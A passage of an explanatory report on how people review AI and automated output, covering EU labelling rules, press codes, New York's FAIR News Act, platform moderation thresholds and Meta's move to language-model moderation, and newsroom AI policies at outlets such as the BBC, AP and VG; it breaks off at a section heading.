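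The European Commission's final code gives the unions most of what they wanted. Media service providers that are already subject to editorial standards and to media regulation or self-regulation may use their existing review procedures. Other signatories, such as companies and research centres, need a written policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility, with role and contact details, and outlines the staff and organisational measures that ensure review before publication. The code expressly exempts these signatories from documenting individual reviews, so it no longer requires them to record the approval date or a reference to the final version. The commitment must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

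Outsiders will find it difficult to check a publisher's claim that a person reviewed an article. Anyone can complain to a national authority that an unlabelled article was unreviewed AI text, but the authority might have only the publisher's description of its usual procedure and any edit history its publishing software keeps. This is probably the right compromise for established newspapers, because officials could misuse a log of approvals. It is less convincing for a company that reviews its own sustainability report and has no confidential sources to protect.

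Few well-known publishers have signed the section for deployers. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 219 signatories to it, including the Lithuanian news companies Delfi, 15min and Lrytas and the Greek media group Alter Ego Media. Advertising agencies, consultancies and software firms are far more common on the list, and none of the large international news agencies is on it. Publishers that haven't signed may still be following the law. A newspaper with established procedures can rely on them under the guidelines, so it gains less from signing than a company without editors.

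### Professional codes

Journalists' professional codes are based on the principle that a publication is responsible for everything it publishes, whatever tools it used. They mostly lack the AI Act's careful definitions, but they cover matters the Act does not, such as whether a newsroom should buy a particular tool.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, addressed that decision in its *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* (2023). The guidelines, which do not bind publishers, cover the process from the initial choice to use AI, through procurement, to the effects on readers, and include a checklist for dealing with suppliers. If a newsroom asks how a transcription tool handles confidential recordings before it uses the tool, it is already exercising oversight. Editors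 who check the finished articles are too late to do this, because the recording has already left the newsroom.

The *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism* (2023) has no legal force either. A commission chaired by the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa drafted it, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, launched it with 16 partner groups. Its ten principles keep human judgement central to editorial decisions and hold outlets accountable for everything they publish. The charter calls on outlets to decide in advance which people are responsible for AI, and to have independent evaluators examine systems before journalists use them. It also calls for a public record of which AI systems an outlet uses and why, which would reveal much less about the outlet's investigations than a log of approvals for each article.

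Press councils, which hear complaints against publications under a shared code, have mostly extended existing duties to AI. Finland's Council for Mass Media did so early, in a 2019 statement. It treated news automation as a journalistic choice for which the editor-in-chief is responsible, and urged newsrooms to tell readers about it. The German Press Council's code makes publications responsible for all editorial content, including artificially generated content.

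A duty to publish accurate information can be stricter than a duty to review articles before publication. If an AI article accuses the wrong man of fraud, a press council can find a breach without establishing whether anyone read the article first, and a label saying that AI wrote it does not excuse the error. But someone usually has to notice the mistake and complain, and press councils have limited sanctions.

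Italy's professional code requires more disclosure than the AI Act. The code of the Order of Journalists, which Italian journalists must join, has covered AI since June 2025. Journalists who use AI must disclose it, verify the sources and the truth of the content, and remain responsible for and in control of the result. If an editor carefully checks an AI translation, the AI Act may not require a label, but the journalist who used the tool must still disclose it under the Italian code. The code places the duty to disclose on the individual journalist, whereas the AI Act places it on the company.

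### New York's FAIR News Act

A New York bill would require news organisations to label content that generative AI has substantially created, and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. State senator Patricia Fahy and assembly member Nily Rozic introduced the bill, the New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act (FAIR News Act), in February 2026. It would also require publishers to tell their journalists how they use AI and to protect confidential sources from AI systems.

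Under that bill, the unread market report would be unlawful even with a label, and the carefully checked translation might need one. Readers would learn more about the use of AI than they do under the EU's rule, but an editor's review would not exempt an article from labelling. The bill will take effect only if both houses of the legislature pass it and the governor signs it. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, after which sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

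Even if New York's bill became law, publishers could challenge it under the First Amendment. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised, partly because it intruded on the work of editors. New York could answer that its bill regulates how newsrooms handle AI output and does not tell editors what to print. That difference is real, but a state official would still have to decide whether an editor had reviewed a news story properly, which is close to what the Swedish and Norwegian unions feared.

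## How do platforms organise human review, and how much of it remains?

On large platforms, people mostly review posts that software flags as suspicious but doesn't score highly enough to remove automatically. They do less of this work than they used to. TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and according to Social Media Today, software made 94.1 percent of those removals without human review. Meta has begun sending doubtful posts to language models instead of people.

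### From a score to a reviewer

A platform has to measure a classifier's accuracy before using it to delete posts. X describes its procedure in a transparency report under the DSA. Staff draw a sample of what the new system would flag, and reviewers check every item. This gives them the system's precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rule. If the precision is high enough, X switches the system on. Depending on how accurate it has been in the past, the system then either acts on posts automatically or sends them to a reviewer.

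After the launch, engineers watch for sudden jumps or drops in the number of posts the system flags, and for changes in how often users' complaints succeed. A jump might come from a spam campaign or from a classifier that has started to mistake a popular joke for a threat, so someone has to read the posts to find out which.

Doubtful posts go into a queue for human review. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software ranks each post by how severe the harm would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A possible suicide threat can therefore be reviewed before an almost certain insult. A post near the bottom may wait until hardly anyone is still looking at it, so whoever sets the ranking also chooses which mistakes the platform corrects late.

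Reviewers can pass hard cases upwards. At X, a reviewer first checks a reported post against the company's rules and then, if it breaks none of them, against local law. If the post isn't obviously illegal, the reviewer can ask for a second or third opinion. The post may then go to specialists in policy or law, and finally to the company's lawyers. X shares the lawyers' conclusion with other moderators so that they handle similar posts the same way.

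Quality checkers within the contractor's team at X re-check some of the reviewers' decisions, and X arranges more training where it finds mistakes. The checkers can catch a moderator who misapplies the guidance, but if the guidance itself is wrong, the moderator and the checker will probably make the same mistake.

Reviewers' decisions also become training data for the next classifier. X trains its models on cases its moderators have reviewed and adds random samples of posts from the platform. Without random samples, a new model would learn mostly from posts that an older model or a user had flagged, and would miss the same kinds of posts they missed. Random samples are also needed to estimate how many rule-breaking posts the software misses, because the posts it flagged don't include them.

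### A million posts

An invented example shows how much depends on the thresholds. Users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. Software removes 6,000 posts by itself with 98 percent precision, so 5,880 of them broke the rules and 120 did not. It sends another 20,000 to reviewers, of which 3,000 break the rules. Reviewing these 20,000 posts at one minute each takes 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. The software leaves up the remaining 974,000 posts, including 1,120 that break the rules. Reviewers will see those 1,120 only if users report them.

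Suppose the platform lowers the upper threshold to save money. The software then removes the 2,000 highest-scoring posts in the queue without human review, and 500 of them are harmless. If the platform raises the threshold instead, reviewers receive 2,000 posts that the software used to remove, and they find that 100 are harmless.

| Upper threshold | Posts the software removes | Wrongful removals by software | Posts sent to reviewers | Review time |
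|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 4,000 | 20 | 22,000 | 367 hours |
| Original | 6,000 | 120 | 20,000 | 333 hours |
| Lowered | 8,000 | 620 | 18,000 | 300 hours |

Each change to the threshold adds or saves about 33 hours of work, but the effect on errors is very uneven because posts with lower scores are less likely to break the rules. Lowering the threshold increases the software's wrongful removals more than fivefold, although its precision falls only from 98 to 92 percent. Raising it leaves another 1,900 posts that do break the rules online until a reviewer reaches them.

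None of this affects the 1,120 violations that the software misses. To find those, the platform would have to lower the bottom threshold and review more posts. If another 50,000 posts contained 500 of the missed violations, reviewers would need 833 extra hours to find them.

The example so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If they misjudge one post in twenty, they will wrongly remove 850 of the 17,000 harmless posts in the original queue, seven times as many as the software does. Because the software decides the easy cases and leaves the harder ones to reviewers, this wouldn't make them worse judges than the software.

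Real error rates can be higher than in the example. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the company's worldwide precision at more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By that estimate, about one removal in ten was a mistake.

### What Facebook left to people

Platforms rely on software far more for some rules than for others. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU, and software made 81 percent of those removals, according to Meta. Spam made up nearly half of the total, and software removed over 99 percent of it. Excluding spam, software made 66 percent of removals. It made only 15 percent of removals for bullying and harassment, and 11 percent for violence and incitement.

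The pattern makes sense because thousands of copies of the same fake advert are easy to recognise, while the same insult can be a joke between friends or part of a campaign against a schoolgirl. People also handled the about 654,000 reports of illegal content that users filed under the DSA in those six months, although Meta reapplied its first decision to duplicates.

So until recently Facebook used people mainly where context mattered most. Language models are meant to take over much of that work.

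### Meta's move to language models

Meta had been preparing the change for some time. According to the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2025), the company said in May 2025 that it was relying more on AI to enforce its rules. In December it announced that it would need less human review in areas newer models could cover, and that its experts would focus on the most sensitive and difficult areas.

In its fuller announcement on 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. The contractors include Accenture, and the new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

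Meta supported the plan with results from early tests. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, none of which review teams had caught. Others dealt with fake celebrity accounts, stolen accounts and fraudulent adverts. These results are useful, but none concerns bullying or incitement, the rules Facebook had relied on people most to enforce.

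In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would let AI take the lead only after the technology had "consistently performed better than our existing systems in all of our tests". Meta compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. People would still write the rules, evaluate the models, make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts and report cases to the police when the law requires it.

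Users can still appeal the deletion of a single post, but Meta did not make the same promise for those appeals. In the EU, Article 20 of the DSA bars platforms from leaving them to software alone. Elsewhere, one model could delete a post and another could reject the user's appeal.

The Financial Times later described a faster change than Meta had announced. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises that report, language models replaced roughly half of all human review requests in 2025, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives the same shares but doesn't date the first one to 2025. If the 2025 date is right, the models had already replaced roughly half of the requests when Meta was still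 calling its use of these systems an experiment in March 2026.

Half of review requests is also much less than half of all moderation decisions. In the invented example, language models would review 10,000 of the 20,000 queued posts and people would review the other 10,000. If the models' share rose to 90 percent, people would have 2,000 posts left, or about 33 hours of work per million uploads. The percentage would not count the 6,000 posts that the older software removes by itself.

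The Financial Times put Meta's savings from shifting review work to AI models at billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says the models do better work. Contractors are losing jobs first, because Meta isn't renewing some of its contracts with the companies that employ them. Some of the work they are losing is repetitive review of graphic material, which few people would choose to do.

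Meta trained the models partly on its reviewers' past decisions, so the models may have learned the reviewers' shared mistakes along with their judgement. The models will also need new examples when slang changes or Meta rewrites a rule. If few people still review posts, Meta will have to pay some reviewers specifically to produce those examples.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10 percent more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that these figures come from internal tests and that nobody has verified them independently. Meta has not explained how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

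Meta hasn't given the underlying error rates either. If human reviewers got 10 percent of decisions wrong, the models got 8.7 percent wrong. If reviewers got 30 percent wrong, the models got about 26 percent wrong, and there would still be good reason to check them. It's also unclear which model Meta tested. According to The Decoder, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and a result for one might not hold for the other.

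An average improvement of 13 percent could include worse results outside English. Suppose reviewers get 10 percent of decisions wrong in every language, while a model gets 8 percent wrong in English, which makes up nine-tenths of the work, and 15 percent wrong in all other languages. The model's average error rate would be 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent lower than the reviewers'. Meta's own condition requires the models to pass "all" of its tests, and its figure therefore doesn't establish that they did.

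On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published anonymous interviews with Meta staff, who said the company's moderation systems often misread context, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee tried several times to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Another said that even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help.

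Summaries of the interviews disagree about the size of the cuts. Dupré reports that some teams are down to two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some have lost two-thirds. A handful of anonymous employees can't establish how often the models go wrong. They may see an unusual number of failures because people bring failures to them, so Meta's average and its employees' complaints could both be accurate.

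Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These are only the cases one organisation could document, as Infobae notes, and they don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it.

Meta could answer much of the criticism by publishing error rates for each rule and language, measured on a random sample labelled by independent people. However, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had started using AI to help measure how much harmful content remains on its platforms. If similar models remove the posts and label the sample, they may make the same mistakes. Meta also disclosed that a software bug had briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in late 2025, whereas individual moderators rarely all start making the same mistake at once.

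### What the Oversight Board can make Meta do

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, as in the Pakistani case, unless doing so could break the law. Under the Board's charter, Meta must also consider taking the same action on identical posts in a similar context, where that is technically and operationally feasible. Meta must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations but may reject them, so the Board can't order it to hire moderators, raise a threshold or publish its test results. Meta funds the Board through a trust.

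By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Oversight Board. Meta says it committed to implementing 80 percent of them or to exploring whether it could. Because that figure combines the two kinds of commitment, it is a poor measure of how often Meta does what the Board recommends.

Meta's Oversight Board has criticised automated enforcement since its first decisions. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed nudity for that purpose. In its 2021 decision, the Board blamed the removal on a lack of proper human oversight. It recommended that Meta tell users when software had removed their posts and, in nudity cases, let them appeal to a person.

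In a Colombian case from 2022, a Meta reviewer wrongly added a cartoon criticising police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and matching software then deleted copies of it across Facebook. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98 percent won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. People had corrected the same mistake about 200 times without anyone removing its cause, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers a way to change the system as well as individual decisions.

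The Board has since addressed how Meta disables whole accounts. On 4 June 2026 it recommended that Meta explain these decisions more clearly and make appeals more effective, with human review of difficult cases, according to Infobae. Meta had already said in March that people would make the final decision on such appeals. In practice, a case may not get that far if the user can't reach anyone who will look at it.

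### TikTok, X and YouTube

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024) and 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Social Media Today), a fall of 41 percent, although the number rose by 64 in the latest half-year. TikTok began counting comments in its removal totals in the second half of 2025, so comparing totals from before and after that change doesn't show whether each moderator's workload has grown.

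According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's own later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of its automated decisions for the second half of 2025 as correct. Even if that rate is right and held for the next six months, the software would have removed more than two million items by mistake in the EU in that time.

X employed far fewer people. An older report, which covers April to September and predates the EU's standard reporting template, lists 1,275 moderators worldwide. Of these, 1,117 worked primarily in English, five in Portuguese and one in Italian. None were listed with Dutch, Swedish or Romanian as a primary or secondary language. An earlier report listed 2,294 moderators, according to the Daily Dot.

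These totals can't reliably rank the companies, because TikTok counts people who work on the EU, while X counts people who handle posts from anywhere. Meta has reported about 15,000 reviewers worldwide, but Social Media Today notes that this figure is hard to compare with TikTok's because it isn't clear how many of them deal with the EU. The standard template, which platforms have used since their reports on the second half of 2025, should remove some of these differences.

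Counts of moderators by language are more useful to users, because a moderator who can't read a post has to rely on a translation that may not convey irony or a threat. Euronews reported that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian in 2024 and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared such counts with its own estimates of how much people post in each language. Across six companies, including YouTube, Meta, TikTok and X, it found far fewer moderators per unit of content for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than for English.

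The companies also measure mistakes differently. TikTok reports the share of automated decisions that its checks confirmed, while X uses the number of complaints and the number that succeed to indicate its possible error rate. According to the European Commission, users across all platforms have appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30 percent of them.

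YouTube's best-known figure, from its worldwide enforcement reports, is the share of removed videos that software detected first. It has been above 90 percent for years. A person may still have watched many of those videos and decided to remove them, so the figure isn't comparable to TikTok's 94.1 percent, which covers only removals without human review.

YouTube also worked with fewer reviewers in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of them at home. It let software remove more videos without waiting for a person, in effect lowering the upper threshold, and accepted more mistakes in exchange for catching more harmful videos. It removed about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly twice the usual number, and many of them broke no rule. By September it was bringing human reviewers back, in effect raising the threshold again.

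### Reddit's volunteers

Reddit leaves most day-to-day moderation to volunteer users, who run its communities, called subreddits, and add local rules to the company's own. A history subreddit, for example, may delete every answer without a source. Reddit's paid staff enforce the rules that apply to the whole site.

The volunteers' main software tool is AutoModerator, which follows rules they write themselves. A community might tell it to delete any post containing a certain slur, and to hold any link from an account less than two days old until a moderator reviews it. These two rules resemble the two thresholds of a larger platform, but AutoModerator applies fixed conditions rather than estimating a probability, so a moderator can read the rule and see exactly why it caught a post.

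Volunteer moderators both write the rules for the software and review what it catches. If the queue fills up with harmless posts, they can change the rule that same evening. A contract moderator at Meta or TikTok would have to persuade another team to change it. The volunteers also usually know the community's subject and its jokes.

Reddit's moderators are unpaid, and some communities have too few of them. A user who objects to a removal usually has to appeal to the moderators who made the rule, so the people responsible for a mistake are also the ones who review it.

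Reddit also has final authority over its volunteer moderators. In June 2023, thousands of communities closed temporarily to protest new charges for outside apps, including some that moderators used to moderate. Reddit warned moderators that it could replace those who kept their communities closed, and removed some of them.

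## How do newsrooms organise human review?

Newsrooms with AI rules mostly require a journalist to check the software's output before publication. They also decide which software journalists may use, what they may use it for and who is responsible for the result.

### Seven controls and the errors they target

Lists of approved tools protect confidential material and keep untested software out of the newsroom. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews, the Wall Street Journal's head of newsroom AI says the newspaper explains to staff in person why they need business-grade tools to protect its journalism. These lists work only if reporters follow them. iAfrica's *African Broadcast Newsrooms Embrace AI But Lack Policies to Govern It* reports that African broadcasters at a March 2026 forum described journalists using personal "shadow tools"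 for transcription and scripts, often without their employers' oversight.

Lists of permitted and banned tasks keep AI away from work where its mistakes would be serious or hard to spot. Bloomberg News bars journalists from using AI to write or edit a story from scratch. The US news site Axios bans generative AI for writing text but allows it for suggesting headlines and image descriptions, which reporters should edit. The distinction is unclear, since a suggested headline is also text that a model wrote.

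Checking AI output against the original source catches invented quotations and mistranslations. The Associated Press, an American news agency, told its staff in 2023 to treat AI output as "unvetted source material", meaning they should check it as they would a stranger's tip. Software can't yet do this checking reliably. Axios keeps testing its in-house editing assistant as a fact-checker, but the assistant still misses errors and flags correct statements as wrong.

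Requiring a named person to sign off prevents the reporter and the editor from each assuming that the other has checked. Bloomberg makes every journalist responsible for every word they publish.

Logs of AI use help editors who discover a mistake find the other articles affected. If a transcription tool turns "fifteen" into "fifty" in one interview, an editor can use the log to find every article that relied on the same tool that month, rather than asking reporters what they remember. The log should probably stay inside the newsroom, for the reasons the Swedish and Norwegian unions gave when they opposed compulsory records.

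Disclosure is meant to stop readers from mistaking artificial material for real, but it doesn't correct errors such as a wrong number. The BBC requires a direct label if AI could materially mislead the audience, for example when AI replaces a contributor's face to hide their identity. Sahan Journal, a nonprofit newsroom in Minnesota, finds that readers react worse when it mentions AI without explaining how and why the newsroom used it.

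Committees can reject a bad tool before anyone depends on it. At Reuters, the editor-in-chief chairs an AI Governance Committee that meets monthly, tests whether the tools people are using and building meet the agency's standards, and gives feedback before approving them. Reuters can also switch a tool off. The regular meetings are useful because a supplier can change the model behind a tool after the committee approves it.

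### The BBC, the Associated Press and the New York Times

The BBC's *Guidance* on AI requires editorial oversight and approval of AI "appropriate to the nature of its use". People may oversee a recommendation engine at a high level, but they must examine the detailed output when AI analyses data for a journalistic project. A senior editorial figure is accountable for deploying each AI tool and for its continued use. Under *Section 3*, the accuracy section of the BBC's editorial guidelines, that person should ask the Editorial Policy team for advice before deploying the tool, and the team may consult an AI Risk Advisory Group.

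The BBC initially barred generative AI from producing news stories or doing factual research, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. It has since run generative AI pilots. Rhodri Talfan Davies, the BBC executive who chaired its steering group on the technology, told IBC that the tools often save time but still need human oversight because they make errors.

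The Associated Press has gradually loosened its rules on AI. In 2023 its staff could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content. The agency then began trials, such as using AI to translate English stories into Spanish and having a member of its Spanish translation staff edit them as necessary before customers received them, according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. By July 2026 journalists could use AI for early research, translation, transcription, headlines and summaries, but not to replace original reporting, source verification or editorial judgement. A journalist must review every output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

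The agency now uses AI for more tasks but has kept human review. Troy Thibodeaux, its director of products and services, told News Machines that some customers at first wanted nothing in their feeds that AI had touched. The agency's standards team helped write the rules, which are reviewed monthly and updated every six months.

The New York Times has separate AI guidelines for freelancers and staff. Freelancers may use generative AI for "high-level" brainstorming, but not to draft, edit, improve or rephrase any part of a story, according to the policy Futurism obtained. They also may not submit material they have put into such a tool, so a freelancer who pastes her finished article into a chatbot to look for typos breaks the rule even if she ignores every suggestion. Staff journalists have a set of approved generative AI tools.

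The difference makes sense because the Times can choose its employees' tools and train them, but it may see only a freelancer's finished article, which also makes the ban hard to enforce. For outside production companies, the BBC makes a senior editorial figure in the production team accountable for the team's use of AI. This wouldn't work for a freelancer who works alone.

### Two hundred articles a day in Norway

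VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day. Journalists write them, and AI then makes suggestions for details such as the headline and the search terms. According to *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), a second model checks these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and an editor may check them too, depending on how the newsroom has set up the system.

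If VG's rejection rate was typical, the second model would keep more than 30 suggestions a day from reaching VG's journalists. But the rate doesn't show how many of the rejected suggestions were good or how many bad ones the model let through.

Trattner directs a research centre at the University of Bergen. He discloses that Schibsted Media, which owns VG, and the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende help fund the centre. He asked both how long the checks take, but neither had measured it, so the figures are estimates.

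Bergens Tidende publishes 15 to 20 stories by its own reporters each day, and AI writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter takes between a few seconds and two minutes to check the short version, and the editor another minute or two. A reporter takes three to five minutes to write one by hand. The two checks can take about four minutes together, so the newspaper saves time mainly if an editor would have read a handwritten version anyway. Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point.

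The reporter can check the short version quickly because she wrote the story. Someone who hadn't worked on it would have to read the whole article first. The task is also narrow. The development editor says the short versions "almost never" contain invented facts, while a colleague at Schibsted, speaking about AI-generated content in general, calls them "surprisingly common".

In September 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI summary saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot, when he had only posed as a Viking for a photographer. Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* reports that newsrooms responded by having a person check AI output before publication.

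Small newspapers face the same problem with fewer people. Fjell-Ljom, a local paper in the town of Røros, tested AI on hundreds of stories. Its editors concluded that a good model isn't enough and that the newsroom has to control the workflow around it (Vold, 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*).

### Why editors say review is under pressure

Media managers in the Reuters Institute's August 2026 study worry that human oversight is falling on editors who were already too busy. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, had to ask middle managers to take it on while they were also responsible for the daily news and story quality.

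Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, describes a different cause of fatigue. Her colleagues go over AI-assisted text with a "fine-tooth comb", even when they would have comfortably published the same text if AI had not been involved. Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review. This sensibly protects reviewers' attention, but it works only if Scroll also produces less AI-assisted text or someone else reviews the rest.

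Managers who count only the time AI saves on drafting may not notice the work it adds. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, the news publishers' association, 42 percent measured AI's success by time saved, the most common measure. Ezra Eeman, who leads WAN-IFRA's work on AI, says the tools still need prompting, checking and editing, and in many cases add steps to the work (Gupta, 2026, *AI at work*).

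None of this contradicts the Norwegian estimates. A reporter can easily check three lines about her own story, but an editor who receives AI-assisted text from a dozen colleagues has to reconstruct what each of them knew. The Reuters Institute's interviews can't show how common the editor's situation is, and they mostly record the views of managers and experts, not of the editors who do the checking.

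### Building the checks into the software

Some publishers are moving their controls from written policy into the publishing system. Where a policy might require reporters to check every AI-written summary, the system can block a summary from publication until the reporter has opened it beside the article and confirmed it. If the AI later rewrites the summary, the system can require a new confirmation. Reporters then don't have to remember the rule, but a confirmation doesn't prove that they read the text.

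Scroll is changing how it stores its journalism. Raghu developed a framework called the News Atom, which labels individual sentences with their origin, attribution and editorial context. If a sentence is labelled as a minister's claim, for example, software could flag a summary that presents it as fact. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether to adopt the framework or a version of it. Someone would still have to check that the labels are correct.

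Newsrooms can also include controls in their contracts with suppliers. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, offers a chatbot for migrants that draws only on selected official sources and its own journalism. Factchequeado negotiated regular automated testing with the company that built the chatbot, and runs its own evaluation every two weeks.

The Belgian publisher Mediahuis has tested using AI agents to produce routine news. According to Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*, the plan that the company's head of AI strategy presented in February 2026 has one agent choose a story, another write it, and others find pictures and check for legal problems and factual errors. A person then reviews the result and publishes it. The reviewer can check the important claims if the sources and the agents' warnings appear beside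 the text, but may miss errors if shown only a polished article, just as an editor may miss a mistranslation that reads fluently.

James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, relies on culture as much as compliance. Thousands of BBC staff already make risky editorial decisions themselves and ask a central team when they need help, and he wants them to handle AI the same way. This is more flexible than software that locks the publish button, but staff have to recognise when they need help.

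### Checking each article or checking the system

Newsrooms automated some reporting long before language models. In 2014 the Associated Press began using software to fill templates with companies' financial results. Editors checked each report at first, but the agency later published most of them without individual checks. Its output rose from about 300 earnings stories a quarter to about 3,000. By contrast, when the BBC used software to write nearly 700 articles on constituency results in the UK general election of December 2019, an editor checked each one before publication.

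Both choices were reasonable. A template makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur, so people can find it by testing the template. Suppose a template writes "profit rose" whenever this year's figure is higher than last year's. It would write that about a company that lost €10 million last year and €5 million this year, although the company made no profit in either year. An editor who tests the template with two losses will find the fault and can correct every future report, whereas one who reads the finished reports might fix one and miss the next. Election results, however, arrive on one night, when a fault could spread across hundreds of articles before anyone has time to learn from it.

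Language models are harder to test because they can describe the same data correctly one day and wrongly the next. Even if editors check 50 random reports and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 6 percent. A website that publishes 200 such reports a day could still be publishing 11 wrong ones. To be equally confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the editors would need to check about 3,000 reports without finding an error.

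Newsrooms can defend reviewing the system rather than each story when reliable data goes into fixed sentences, a mistake would do little harm, and someone monitors the output and can stop publication. They should review each story when the wording varies or an error could damage someone's reputation. Business Insider's AI News Desk, a pilot that began in late 2025, covered both kinds of story. According to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*, human editors oversaw its AI-generated stories, which ranged from lottery jackpots to obituaries of chief executives. Editors could reasonably review only the system that produces the lottery reports, provided the numbers came straight from the organiser. Someone should read every obituary, at least to confirm the death.

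Individual review can also miss problems that only a system review will find. Fletcher gives the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, a pattern that appears across 10,000 articles but looks normal in any one of them. *Policies in Parallel* (2026) warns that recommendation engines can discriminate against groups of users, and this can happen without any single article being wrong. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, expects system review to become more necessary as newsrooms rely more on generative AI. Newsrooms should still review risky texts individually as well, because a system that performs well on average can still produce an article that wrongly accuses someone.

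### What the policies leave out

Most newsroom AI policies stress principles and give little practical guidance, according to CNTI (2026), a research brief from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation. They rarely cover how to buy tools, although a tool's algorithms may subtly influence editorial decisions. A reporter told to use AI "responsibly" still doesn't know whether she may upload a leaked document or how many translated quotations she must check against the original. Al Jazeera's *سياسات الذكاء الاصطناعي بغرف الأخبار بحاجة إلى موجهات إجرائية*, a report on the same brief, adds that policies pay too little attention to training journalists to spot bias in translation and transcription tools.

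Enforcement is weak as well. A working paper from the Oxford Internet Institute compared the rules of dozens of newsrooms in 12 countries and found them strikingly similar, with few plans to enforce them, according to America's Newspapers' *Newsroom AI guidelines lack teeth, study finds*. That research dates from the first wave of policies, and some publishers have since added committees and training. Tomás Dodds of Leiden University considers the similarity bad news, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI newsroom guidelines look very similar, says researcher who studied them*. A local newspaper that copies a national broadcaster's rules may promise checks it doesn't have the staff to perform.

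Some editors prefer broad principles to detailed rules. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that detailed rules quickly become outdated. He doubts that anyone ever looks at his own company's policy and relies on its editorial culture instead. That may work in a newsroom where people know each other well, but a new freelancer can't look up unwritten norms. Reuters, by contrast, requires everybody to take an updated AI course each year that covers its policies and the available tools.

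Data on how many journalists have rules for using AI are patchy. In late 2024, about 80 percent of 221 journalists from the Global South told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that their newsrooms had no AI policy. CNTI says the share has almost certainly changed since. According to Gupta, 56 percent of journalists in the United Kingdom use AI at least weekly, but that figure doesn't show how many have read their employer's rules. In the survey of 448 newsrooms, skills gaps were the most common barrier to adopting AI, at 61 percent, so even journalists who know they must check the output may not know what to look for.

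## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's mistakes, but how many depends heavily on the kind of mistake. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, in a study titled *Bias in the Loop*. Participants caught 82 percent of the figures with muddled digits but only 31 percent of those that broke a rule about which figures count. Few experiments have tested professional moderators or editors, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, including aviation, medicine and the courts.

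### Why reviewers miss errors

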